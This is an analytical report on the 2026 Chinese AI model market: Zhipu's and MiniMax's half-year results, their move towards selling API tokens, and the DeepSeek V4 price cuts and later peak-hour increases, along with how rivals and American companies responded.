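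Zhipu told investors that it was short of chips rather than customers. It had an interest in saying so, but its accounts support the claim. At the end of June it had paid RMB1.24 billion ($185 million) in advance, mostly for computing services, compared with RMB116 million six months earlier. It is unlikely to have paid so much in advance if it already had idle machines.

Agents caused much of the shortage, and GitHub, the American code-hosting company, also had trouble serving them. It tightened the limits on its Copilot coding assistant and stopped accepting new individual subscribers. In a statement quoted by Willison, GitHub said long agent sessions regularly used far more computing power than it had designed its plans to support. American developers therefore could not simply escape Zhipu's price increases by going back to a cheap, unlimited subscription at home.

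Better models gave customers a reason to accept the higher prices. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Zhipu cites the Artificial Analysis index, on which its flagship's score rose from 32 for GLM-4.6 to 60 for GLM-5.3, released in August. Over the same eleven months, the cost of completing a test task in the index stayed at around $0.20. Since the price per token had more than doubled by GLM-5.1, the newer models must have used fewer tokens per task or more of the cheaper cached tokens. If this is also true of customers' own work, some of them paid no more for a finished job even though the price per token had doubled. But Zhipu chose the comparison, and test tasks may be a poor guide to the cost of working on a company's real code.

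Despite the scarcity, Zhipu was not completely free to set its prices, because it published its models' weights and other companies could host them. When demand from abroad jumped again after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Zhipu could handle only about 10% of the calls to the model, according to Wallstreetcn. Third-party hosts served most of the rest, so Zhipu missed out on much of the revenue. It later signed agreements with several large cloud companies to share what they earn from hosting GLM, and expected the first income in October.

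### What the 101% increase measures

Zhipu told investors that its platform was handling more than 40 times as many tokens in late August as at the start of the year, and that its average API price had doubled. If both figures applied to the whole cloud business, cloud revenue would have risen about 80-fold.

Cloud revenue grew by much less than 80 times. In the second half of 2025 it was equivalent to about $46 million a year, and 80 times that would be $3.7 billion. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports annual recurring revenue (ARR, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $1.6 billion for August. Average revenue per token across the whole platform therefore probably fell slightly, even as API customers paid more.

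The most likely explanation is that the 101% figure covers only customers who pay by the token. It would then exclude free use and the coding plan, whose usage grew more than 23-fold. Free or cheap use was high in August, when Zhipu tested a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under another name. The model processed 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 10 trillion a day, compared with 4.2 trillion a day for all of Zhipu's models together in November 2025.

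### Zhipu's first half of 2026

Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold from a year earlier, to RMB953.9 million ($142 million), and exceeded its revenue for the whole of 2025.

| Zhipu | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | RMB29.1 million | RMB161.3 million | RMB825.2 million |
| On-premise revenue | RMB161.8 million | RMB372.2 million | RMB128.7 million |
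| Cloud share of revenue | 15.2% | 30.2% | 86.5% |
| Cloud gross margin | −0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Company gross margin | 50.0% | about 38% | 26.4% |
| Adjusted net loss | RMB1.75 billion | about RMB1.43 billion | RMB1.96 billion |

First-half figures overstate the cloud share of revenue, because customers accept most on-premise systems later in the year. But cloud revenue was also more than 28 times as high as in the first half of 2025, and this timing does not affect that comparison.

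Most of this money probably came from customers who paid by the token rather than from coding subscriptions. Zhipu's accounts separate revenue booked at a single moment from revenue spread over time. If Zhipu still books subscriptions evenly over their term, they belong in the second group, which came to only RMB99.6 million for the whole company. Subscriptions therefore supplied at most 12% of cloud revenue, which is plausible because Zhipu rationed the coding plan for most of the period. The API price mattered more to Zhipu's revenue than the much-discussed price of the coding plan.

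### How the cloud margin rose while the company's fell

A company's gross margin is the average of its products' margins, weighted by revenue. Zhipu's cloud margin rose by 25 percentage points, but cloud services were still less profitable than the installations that had brought in most of its revenue a year earlier. Changing the margins and the revenue shares one at a time shows the effect of each.

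| Calculation | Company gross margin |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025: 15.2% cloud at −0.4%, 84.8% on-premise at 59.1% | 50.0% |
| Change the mix to 86.5% cloud and 13.5% on-premise | 7.6% |
| Raise the cloud margin to 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Lower the on-premise margin to 37.9% | 26.4% |

The change in sales mix alone would have cut Zhipu's gross margin almost to zero, but improvement in the cloud business offset about half of that fall. Gross profit still rose from RMB95.4 million to RMB251.6 million ($37 million), because revenue grew enough to outweigh the drop in margin from about half to about a quarter.

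The small rise in the cloud margin is harder to explain. The margin for the half-year was only two percentage points higher than in the previous six months, yet Zhipu says its inference cost per token fell by 80% from the start of the year to late August. If a token sold for 100 units in late 2025 and cost 78 to produce, doubling the price and cutting the cost by 80% would raise the margin from 22% to 92%.

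Timing explains part of the gap, because both changes run to the end of August and the accounts stop in June. Zhipu first used its large cluster of Chinese-made chips at full scale in August, for GLM-5.3-Flash, so much of the saving probably came too late to affect the results. The coding plan would also have lowered the margin, at least for subscribers who used most of their allowance. If the saving is as large as Zhipu says and prices hold, the margin for the second half of 2026 should be far higher.

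On the September call, Zhipu's managers described a plan to spend RMB30 billion ($4.5 billion) on computing capacity, 60% of it for inference. 吕 reports their estimate that the inference business could in theory reach an 80% gross margin and bring in RMB40 billion a year. The estimate assumes that the chips are always in use and that every customer pays full price, neither of which was true in the first half.

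### Did Zhipu choose to leave on-premise work?

Zhipu calls the shift to API sales "an inevitable consequence of a generational leap in model capability". It argues that newer models can finish a whole coding task, so customers pay for each use instead of buying a tool to install. Zhipu also attributes the shift to its deliberate retreat from on-premise licences, as it became more selective about the industries it served.

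The first part of the explanation fits the timing. Cloud revenue rose sharply after the release of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and again after GLM-5, while prices were rising. Buyers who only wanted the cheapest tokens would have left.

Cloud services' share of Zhipu's revenue rose mainly because the cloud business grew so much. The company's deliberate retreat from licences contributed little. If on-premise revenue had stayed at RMB161.8 million instead of falling by 20.5%, cloud services would still have supplied 84% of the total. If on-premise revenue had doubled, they would have supplied 72%.

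Zhipu says that some buyers of its installed general-purpose models gradually switched to the API, as Gartner had predicted in August 2024. But Gartner expected falling prices to draw companies to the cloud, and these customers switched while Zhipu was charging more. The switch cannot explain most of the API's growth, because revenue from installed general-purpose models fell by RMB80.5 million, only a tenth as much as cloud revenue rose.

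The size of the new models probably encouraged the move. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and customers need at least eight high-end chips to run it. Hugging Face considers it "mostly an API model" for that reason. A year earlier, Zhipu was promoting reasoning models that could run on a single chip.

Zhipu's on-premise margin fell to 37.9% because both of its on-premise products became less profitable. The margin on agents fell from 64.6% in the first half of 2025 to 35.6%, and the margin on general-purpose models fell from 58.5% to 42.3%. Zhipu's own explanation is less convincing. It says that high-margin general-purpose models shrank while agents, which are still at an early stage, made up more of the business. But agents had the higher margin in the first half of 2025, so if each product had kept its old margin, the new mix would have raised the on-premise margin to about 61%.

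Elsewhere in the announcement, Zhipu gives better reasons. It spent more on developing and delivering agents for a wider range of customers, and the costs of maintaining general-purpose models did not fall as quickly as sales. Competition from free models such as DeepSeek's may also have reduced prices. The business's margin dropped by more than a third in a year, which made it easier to give up, so Zhipu's choice is hard to separate from market pressure.

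Zhipu expects large companies and public bodies to keep buying installed systems, but now describes these sales as a supplement to its main business.

### Reasons for doubt

Yicai, which published 吕's article, had reported on 1 September that Zhipu's half-year revenue fell short of market expectations. Analysts expected full-year revenue of RMB5 billion and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a J.P. Morgan note cited by Mo and Baptista (2026). Zhipu earned less than a fifth of that revenue in the first half. To reach RMB5 billion, it would need about RMB675 million a month for the rest of the year, more than four times its first-half average.

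Zhipu's total loss shrank by 12.1%, to RMB2.07 billion ($308 million), mainly because the rights held by its early investors ended when it listed and no longer added a large non-cash cost. Its adjusted net loss, however, grew by 12.1%. It would have grown faster without RMB144 million from Zhipu's share of profits at companies it partly owns, ten times as much as a year earlier.

Zhipu's adjusted loss per RMB1 of revenue fell to RMB2.1, from RMB9.2 a year earlier. Its gross profit still covered only 12% of the RMB2.13 billion it spent on research and development.

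Cloud sales are also less profitable than the on-premise sales they replaced. Zhipu needed RMB1.7 of on-premise revenue to make RMB1 of gross profit in the first half of 2025, and RMB4.1 of cloud revenue to make the same profit in 2026. To match its old on-premise margin, Zhipu would have to raise its prices or cut its costs much further, but Mo and Baptista noted in August that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, were cutting their prices.

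Customers had not yet paid for much of the revenue. They owed Zhipu RMB783 million at the end of June, up from RMB303 million in December. Most of the June balance was from invoices less than three months old, so it may only reflect fast growth in the spring and the 60 days that Zhipu gives some cloud customers to pay.

### MiniMax moves the same way

MiniMax's business changed similarly without a comparable price increase. The company kept its M2 prices for the successor model, M3, according to Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), a company publicity piece. The table is based on MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

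| MiniMax | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | $9.2 million (30.3%) | $73.9 million (63.4%) |
| AI-native products | $21.2 million (69.7%) | $42.6 million (36.6%) |
| Mainland China | $8.6 million (28.2%) | $45.7 million (39.2%) |
| Rest of the world | $21.9 million (71.8%) | $70.8 million (60.8%) |
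| Company gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Adjusted net loss | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

According to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), MiniMax's Open Platform had overtaken its apps as the main source of revenue. App revenue doubled, but platform revenue rose eightfold. MiniMax attributes this rise to more paying users and companies, more API calls and the quick adoption of its Token Plan subscription. By July its models were processing 20 times as many tokens as in January. MiniMax says agents were making demand for inference grow faster than the number of users or messages.

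Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) interprets this as the end of MiniMax's search for a hugely popular app. Consumer apps face heavy competition and lose users easily, whereas one business customer using agents can generate a great many calls. Growth was also speeding up. Huxiu reports that second-quarter revenue rose 81.8% from the first quarter, which makes it about $75 million.

Overseas revenue more than tripled, but its share of total revenue fell because revenue from mainland China rose more than fivefold. MiniMax does not say which products Chinese customers bought. The increase most likely came from the platform, which was growing fastest and had supplied most of MiniMax's mainland revenue a year earlier. If so, Chinese companies had become willing to spend much more on a domestic API, even though prices in China had collapsed.

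MiniMax's gross margin roughly halved in six months, though the company presents it as an improvement because it was higher than in the first half of 2025. Digital Today reported a margin of 25.4% for the whole of 2025, and removing the first half leaves about 34% for the second.

The platform was probably responsible. Its gross margin had been 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. At that margin, its revenue in the first half of 2026 would have produced $51 million of gross profit, but the whole company made only $20.8 million. For the platform to have kept that margin, the apps would have had to make a gross loss of $30 million. If the apps instead kept their 4.7% margin from the earlier period, the platform's margin fell to about 25%, almost the same as Zhipu's cloud margin.

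This estimate depends on the apps, but the margin on MiniMax's platform very likely fell. It had stayed high through the price war partly because the platform also sold licences, dedicated capacity, speech and video. Once ordinary token sales made up most of the revenue, the platform began to resemble Zhipu's cloud business, with rapid growth and a modest margin.

MiniMax's research and development costs also rose, by 138.8% to $296.9 million, or 14 times its gross profit, while its selling expenses fell by 17.9%. The ratio of its adjusted loss to revenue fell from 4.6 to 2.5, slightly worse than Zhipu's 2.1.

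### After June

The Hong Kong exchange requires results only twice a year, so the latest figures for both companies come from their managers. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in late August that the company's ARR had passed $800 million. Business customers accounted for about 80% of it, up from about 30% a year earlier, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). If MiniMax calculates ARR in the usual way, it was selling about $67 million a month, nearly three times its monthly average for the second quarter.

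Zhipu's ARR rose even faster. TMTPost's *5个月10倍* reported in July that it had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in about five months. It reached $1.6 billion in August and $1.8 billion in early September, or about RMB1 billion a month. If Zhipu can turn that into booked revenue, it will easily meet the analysts' forecast for the year.

In September, after raising another $5 billion in shares and debt, Zhipu increased its ARR target for the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. It said computing capacity would no longer limit its growth in the short term. Scarce capacity had helped Zhipu raise prices, and with new chips to use, it has a reason to attract customers again.

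The target also includes business that Zhipu has yet to deliver. The company reported more than RMB1 billion ($150 million) of orders for professional work, led by cybersecurity, in the month after it released GLM-5.3. 吕 cautions that orders are not revenue and that it is not yet clear whether these customers will renew.

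## April to December 2026: DeepSeek cuts prices again

On 24 April 2026, two weeks after Zhipu raised the overseas price of its cheapest coding subscription to $18 a month, DeepSeek released previews of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. It discounted V4-Pro by 75% the next day and made the lower price permanent from the end of May. Other Chinese companies also cut prices. In August, eleven weeks after the permanent price took effect, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's output price at busy hours to more than it had charged at launch.

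### What DeepSeek charged

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek published the weights of both.

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at prices similar to those of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave* gives V4-Pro's price as RMB12 ($1.74) per million input tokens and RMB24 ($3.48) per million output tokens. GLM-5.1 cost less for input ($1.40) and more for output ($4.40). V4-Flash was much cheaper, at RMB1 for input and RMB2 for output, the same prices DeepSeek had charged for V2 in May 2024.

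On 25 April DeepSeek announced two price cuts. It took 75% off all of V4-Pro's prices, at first only until 5 May. It also cut the price of cached input, such as the code an agent resends at every step, by 90% for all its models. Parameter (2026) reports that this second cut was permanent from the start. Both cuts applied to V4-Pro's cached input, so its price fell by 97.5%.

DeepSeek later extended the 75% discount to 31 May. Before the discount expired, the company announced that it would cut the official price to a quarter of the original. *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent* (2026) quotes the notice.

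The table combines these figures with the August rates from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The last column uses the same token mix as the earlier averages for a coding agent.

| Price per million tokens | Cached input | Other input | Output | Average for a coding agent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, 24 April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.34 |
| V4-Pro, 25 April to mid-August | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.055 |
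| V4-Pro from mid-August, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.10 |
| V4-Pro from mid-August, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.21 |
| V4-Flash, 24 April | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.042 |
| V4-Flash, 25 April to mid-August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.019 |
| V4-Flash from mid-August, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.069 |

A coding agent's average price on V4-Pro fell by 84%, more than the advertised 75%, because most of its input is cached. A customer sending unrelated questions saved 75%. V4-Flash's output price did not change in the spring, but a coding agent's average price on that model fell by more than half.

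Even at the lower price, V4-Pro was not the cheapest model on the market. The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated* lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, although it also claims that V4-Pro undercut that model.

DeepSeek began to reverse its price cuts on 29 June, when it told customers that it would double V4's prices during Chinese working hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). That plan apparently never took effect, because Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) still describes the old prices as flat rates. A much larger increase took effect on 17 August, Beijing time. At peak hours, V4-Pro's output price rose 4.5-fold, its ordinary input price tripled and its cached input price rose twelvefold, the "1,100%" increase reported in headlines.

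Off-peak prices are half of peak prices. On weekdays, peak prices apply from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, which covers most of a Chinese office day and almost none of an American one. At launch, the heavy coding subscriber in the earlier example would have paid about $530 a month for 1.6 billion tokens on V4-Pro. The same usage would have cost $87 during the discount and, from August, about $330 in China or half that for someone working American hours.

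### The share price falls of April

Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax each fell about 9% on Friday 24 April, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026). On Monday 27 April, MiniMax fell another 10% and Zhipu another 3.4%. Over the two days, MiniMax lost about 18% and Zhipu about 12%.

Friday's fall came before the discount, when V4-Pro cost roughly as much as Zhipu's flagship. Investors may have been reacting to the quality of the model, to V4-Flash's price or to DeepSeek's statement that V4-Pro would become much cheaper later in the year. On Monday, the first trading day after the discount, the gap between the two companies' share price moves fits their positions. MiniMax was selling cheap models, while Zhipu had more customers than it could serve and was raising its prices. But Tencent had also just released a new flagship, and two days of share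 prices are too little evidence to separate these causes.

Investors' fears about Zhipu's sales did not come true over the next few months, when its recurring revenue kept climbing.

### Lower costs and Huawei chips

DeepSeek's explanation is partly technical. V4 continues the work on memory that made V2 cheap. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the model merges the keys and values stored for several neighbouring tokens into one entry, scores the merged entries for relevance, and reads only the highest-scoring ones for each new token. This reduces the memory and computation needed per token, and the saving grows with the length of the conversation.

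This design also helps explain why DeepSeek could cut the price of cached input so far. The provider has already done the arithmetic for cached text, so its remaining cost is mostly for storing and loading the result. A smaller store makes both cheaper. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model DeepSeek released in September, reduced the main store to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, and the copy kept on disk or in ordinary memory to about an eighth. A 32,000-token conversation that took up 2.2 gigabytes on DeepSeek-V3 needs about 28 megabytes on the new model, plus a small store of fixed size for the most recent text.

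Agents read far more than they write, and DeepSeek also designed V4.1-Flash around that. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Most of the input passes through only the first half of the network, which nearly halves the computation needed to process new text.

However, DeepSeek made the spring cut to V4-Pro's price a day after releasing the model, so technical savings cannot explain the timing. The launch price probably reflected scarce chips as well as running costs. DeepSeek said V4-Pro cost up to twelve times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters.

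Many accounts link the low prices to Huawei, whose chips can run V4. Huawei confirmed that its whole range of Ascend supernodes (large groups of connected chips) supports V4. It also said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and neither company's statement gives the cost of running V4 on Ascend.

The timing also makes Huawei chips a less likely reason for the spring cut. DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to drop sharply once Huawei's new Ascend 950 supernodes were running at scale in the second half of the year. But the price fell before then and rose in August. Huawei's chips may still have lowered DeepSeek's costs, or allowed it to plan for lower costs, but the public evidence shows only that they can run the model.

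DeepSeek may also have accepted a very thin margin. In June, an industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). Such prices would have left DeepSeek almost nothing to pay for chips, but the claim comes from one anonymous source and DeepSeek does not publish accounts.

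In August DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). This suggests a shortage of capacity, and cheaper evenings and weekends would help spread demand. DeepSeek also had a financial motive, because it was raising money and preparing to list its shares. Both reasons fit the dilemma described in *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a Caixin article in The Business Times. Higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect margins, while lower prices win users and market share.

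### Who followed by June

Jiang writes that DeepSeek's permanent discount forced rivals such as ByteDance and Tencent to follow. The documented cuts were narrower than that suggests.

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, made the largest cut, lowering the price of its MiMo-V2.5 model by up to 99%, according to Jungco (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*. That was the largest reduction on any of the model's prices, so most customers' bills must have fallen by less. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose about elevenfold, to 1.7 trillion tokens, but if every price had fallen by 99%, Xiaomi would have needed a hundred times the volume to keep its revenue.

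In mid-June ByteDance cut its video prices by releasing a smaller model, Seedance 2.0 mini. It charged RMB23 ($3.40) per million tokens to turn an image into a video, well below the previous version's price. The new model competed with MiniMax's Hailuo app and video API, not with its text models.

Tencent Cloud halved the price of MiniMax-M3 on its own platform for input, output and cached input. Customers buying directly from MiniMax did not get the discount. Either Tencent or MiniMax could have absorbed it.

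Alibaba was cutting prices by August, as Mo and Baptista reported, but the evidence that it had followed DeepSeek by June is thin.

Analysts expected more cuts. The source for the often-cited Bank of America Securities analysis is *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article of 16 June. It gives two reasons for expecting prices to keep falling: models were becoming more alike in ability, and they were getting cheaper to run. Both remained true over the summer, but DeepSeek raised its prices two months after the article. The analysts had given too little weight to the chip shortage.

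### How MiniMax and Zhipu responded

MiniMax mostly held its prices. It launched M3 around the beginning of June at the same API prices as the older M2, $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. M3 cost less than the discounted V4-Pro for input but more for output. V4-Flash was far cheaper than M3 for both.

Jungco reports that MiniMax sold subscriptions alongside token billing, for $7.24 to $69.28 a month (about RMB49 to RMB469). The cheapest tier of its earlier coding plan had cost $10, though that may have been the price for overseas customers. Subscriptions bring in predictable income from people who might otherwise switch to whichever API is cheapest at the time. Token billing avoids the losses that heavy users can cause on a flat fee.

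Zhipu responded in August with a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at one-tenth of GLM-5.2's price. It kept GLM-5.3, its new top model, for long and difficult tasks, and aimed the Flash model at cost-conscious customers who make many simple requests. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token. In the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Zhipu says that the model outperforms GLM-5.2 and is about as cost-effective for coding on Chinese-made chips as on mainstream imported ones.

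The two models differ less in cost per task than in price per token. GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.045 per test task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about $0.20 for Zhipu's flagships. If GLM-5.3 has the same price per token as GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash must have used more than twice as many tokens per task as GLM-5.3.

Selling a cheap model alongside an expensive one is a gamble, because it raises revenue from customers who would otherwise have left but lowers it from those who would have kept using the expensive model. Suppose a company uses 1 billion tokens a month for coding agents, 900 million of them on simple work. At GLM-5.2's average price of $0.41 per million tokens, it pays Zhipu $410. If it moves the simple work to GLM-5.3-Flash, it pays $37 for that and $41 for the rest, so Zhipu's revenue falls by 81% to $78. But if Zhipu had no cheap model and the company took its simple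 work to DeepSeek, Zhipu would receive only $41.

Zhipu had good reason to worry about customers leaving. From late April to mid-August, running a coding agent on V4-Pro cost about 13% as much as running it on GLM-5.2. Even after the August price increase, V4-Pro cost half as much as GLM-5.2 at peak hours and a quarter as much at other times. The official version of V4-Pro, released that month, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GLM-5.2, according to Caixin Global.

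*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article adapted from the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes some Chinese companies competing on cost and others on performance, with at least one charging top prices for its best model. Zhipu was trying to compete on both cost and performance.

### American cuts and autumn prices

By August, American companies were competing on price too, as Zhipu's chairman had predicted. OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 and launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model.

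Only OpenAI's changes lowered the price of models already on sale. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cheaper American models partly to companies switching to DeepSeek and Moonshot as their AI bills grew. Zhipu's and MiniMax's overseas customers also wanted to reduce their growing AI bills, so the American cuts threatened a market both companies depended on.

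DeepSeek cut its prices again on 10 September, when it replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. The new model cost RMB1 ($0.15) for input and RMB4 ($0.60) for output at off-peak times, and twice that at peak, TechNode (2026) reported. Cached input cost RMB0.02 off-peak. Running an agent at peak hours cost about a third less than on V4-Flash. The new peak price was the same as MiniMax's for M2 and M3.

DeepSeek had planned to send all V4-Pro requests to the new model as well, but cancelled the change before it took effect. V4-Pro stayed on sale at its August prices, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). DeepSeek released an improved version of V4.1-Flash on 17 October at the same price.

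OpenAI went lower still on 22 September with GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cached input. For a coding agent, these prices average $0.024 per million tokens, the same as V4.1-Flash's off-peak average and half its peak average. GLM-5.3-Flash would average $0.041, assuming its price for cached input is also a tenth of GLM-5.2's. This comparison leaves out differences in quality, but a Chinese seller could no longer assume that its cheapest model would undercut an American one.

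The broker Daiwa's index of token prices fell by about 25% between August and early November, according to 智通财经's *大和：中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配 短期看好IaaS相关企业* (2026). Average list prices fell by about 31% at OpenAI and 47% at Anthropic. Daiwa expected the price war to slow model companies' growth in the short term and preferred companies that rent out computing infrastructure.

Prices did not fall steadily. In late October, Chinese model companies joined the Double 11 shopping festival for the first time but left their token prices largely unchanged, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness* (2026). On 15 November, the OpenRouter price of V4.1-Flash fell 83%, to about $0.05 for input and $0.20 for output, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026). Overfeed.news, an automated tracker, attributes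 the cut to DeepSeek, but the cheaper offer may have come from another company hosting the published weights.

### The two price wars compared

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | DeepSeek-V2, released 6 May | DeepSeek-V4-Pro discount, 25 April, permanent from 31 May |
| Size of cuts | 80% to 100% for the best-documented light and general-purpose models; flagships later and less evenly | 75% for V4-Pro, 97.5% for its cached input, mostly reversed at peak hours in August |
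| Who cut | Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent | Xiaomi widely; ByteDance and Tencent on single products; OpenAI from August; Zhipu through a new cheap model |
| State of demand | Companies were only starting to adopt language models | Agents used more tokens than Zhipu could supply |
| Zhipu's cloud revenue | Up 68% from the first half of 2024 to the second | Up fivefold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 |
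| Zhipu's cloud margin, same periods | Fell from 28.6% to −11.7% | Rose from 22.4% to 24.6% |
| MiniMax's platform revenue | Up about threefold in 2024 | Up eightfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 |
| MiniMax's platform margin | Fell from 75.1% in 2023 to 63.2% in 2024 | Probably fell from 69.4% in early and mid-2025 to about 25% in the first half of 2026 |

Zhipu's margin held up better this time, most likely because demand exceeded its capacity. Zhipu was short of chips in the spring of 2026, so unlike in 2024, it could lose some customers to a cheaper rival and still sell all its capacity. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, which suggests that it could not have served the whole market at its May prices either.

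MiniMax had less protection, but its shift towards ordinary token sales probably explains part of its lower margin.

The 2026 figures also come too early to be conclusive. Both companies' latest accounts end on 30 June, less than ten weeks after V4's release. The second-half results, due in early 2027, will be the first to include GLM-5.3-Flash, the American price cuts and the new computing capacity that ended Zhipu's shortage.
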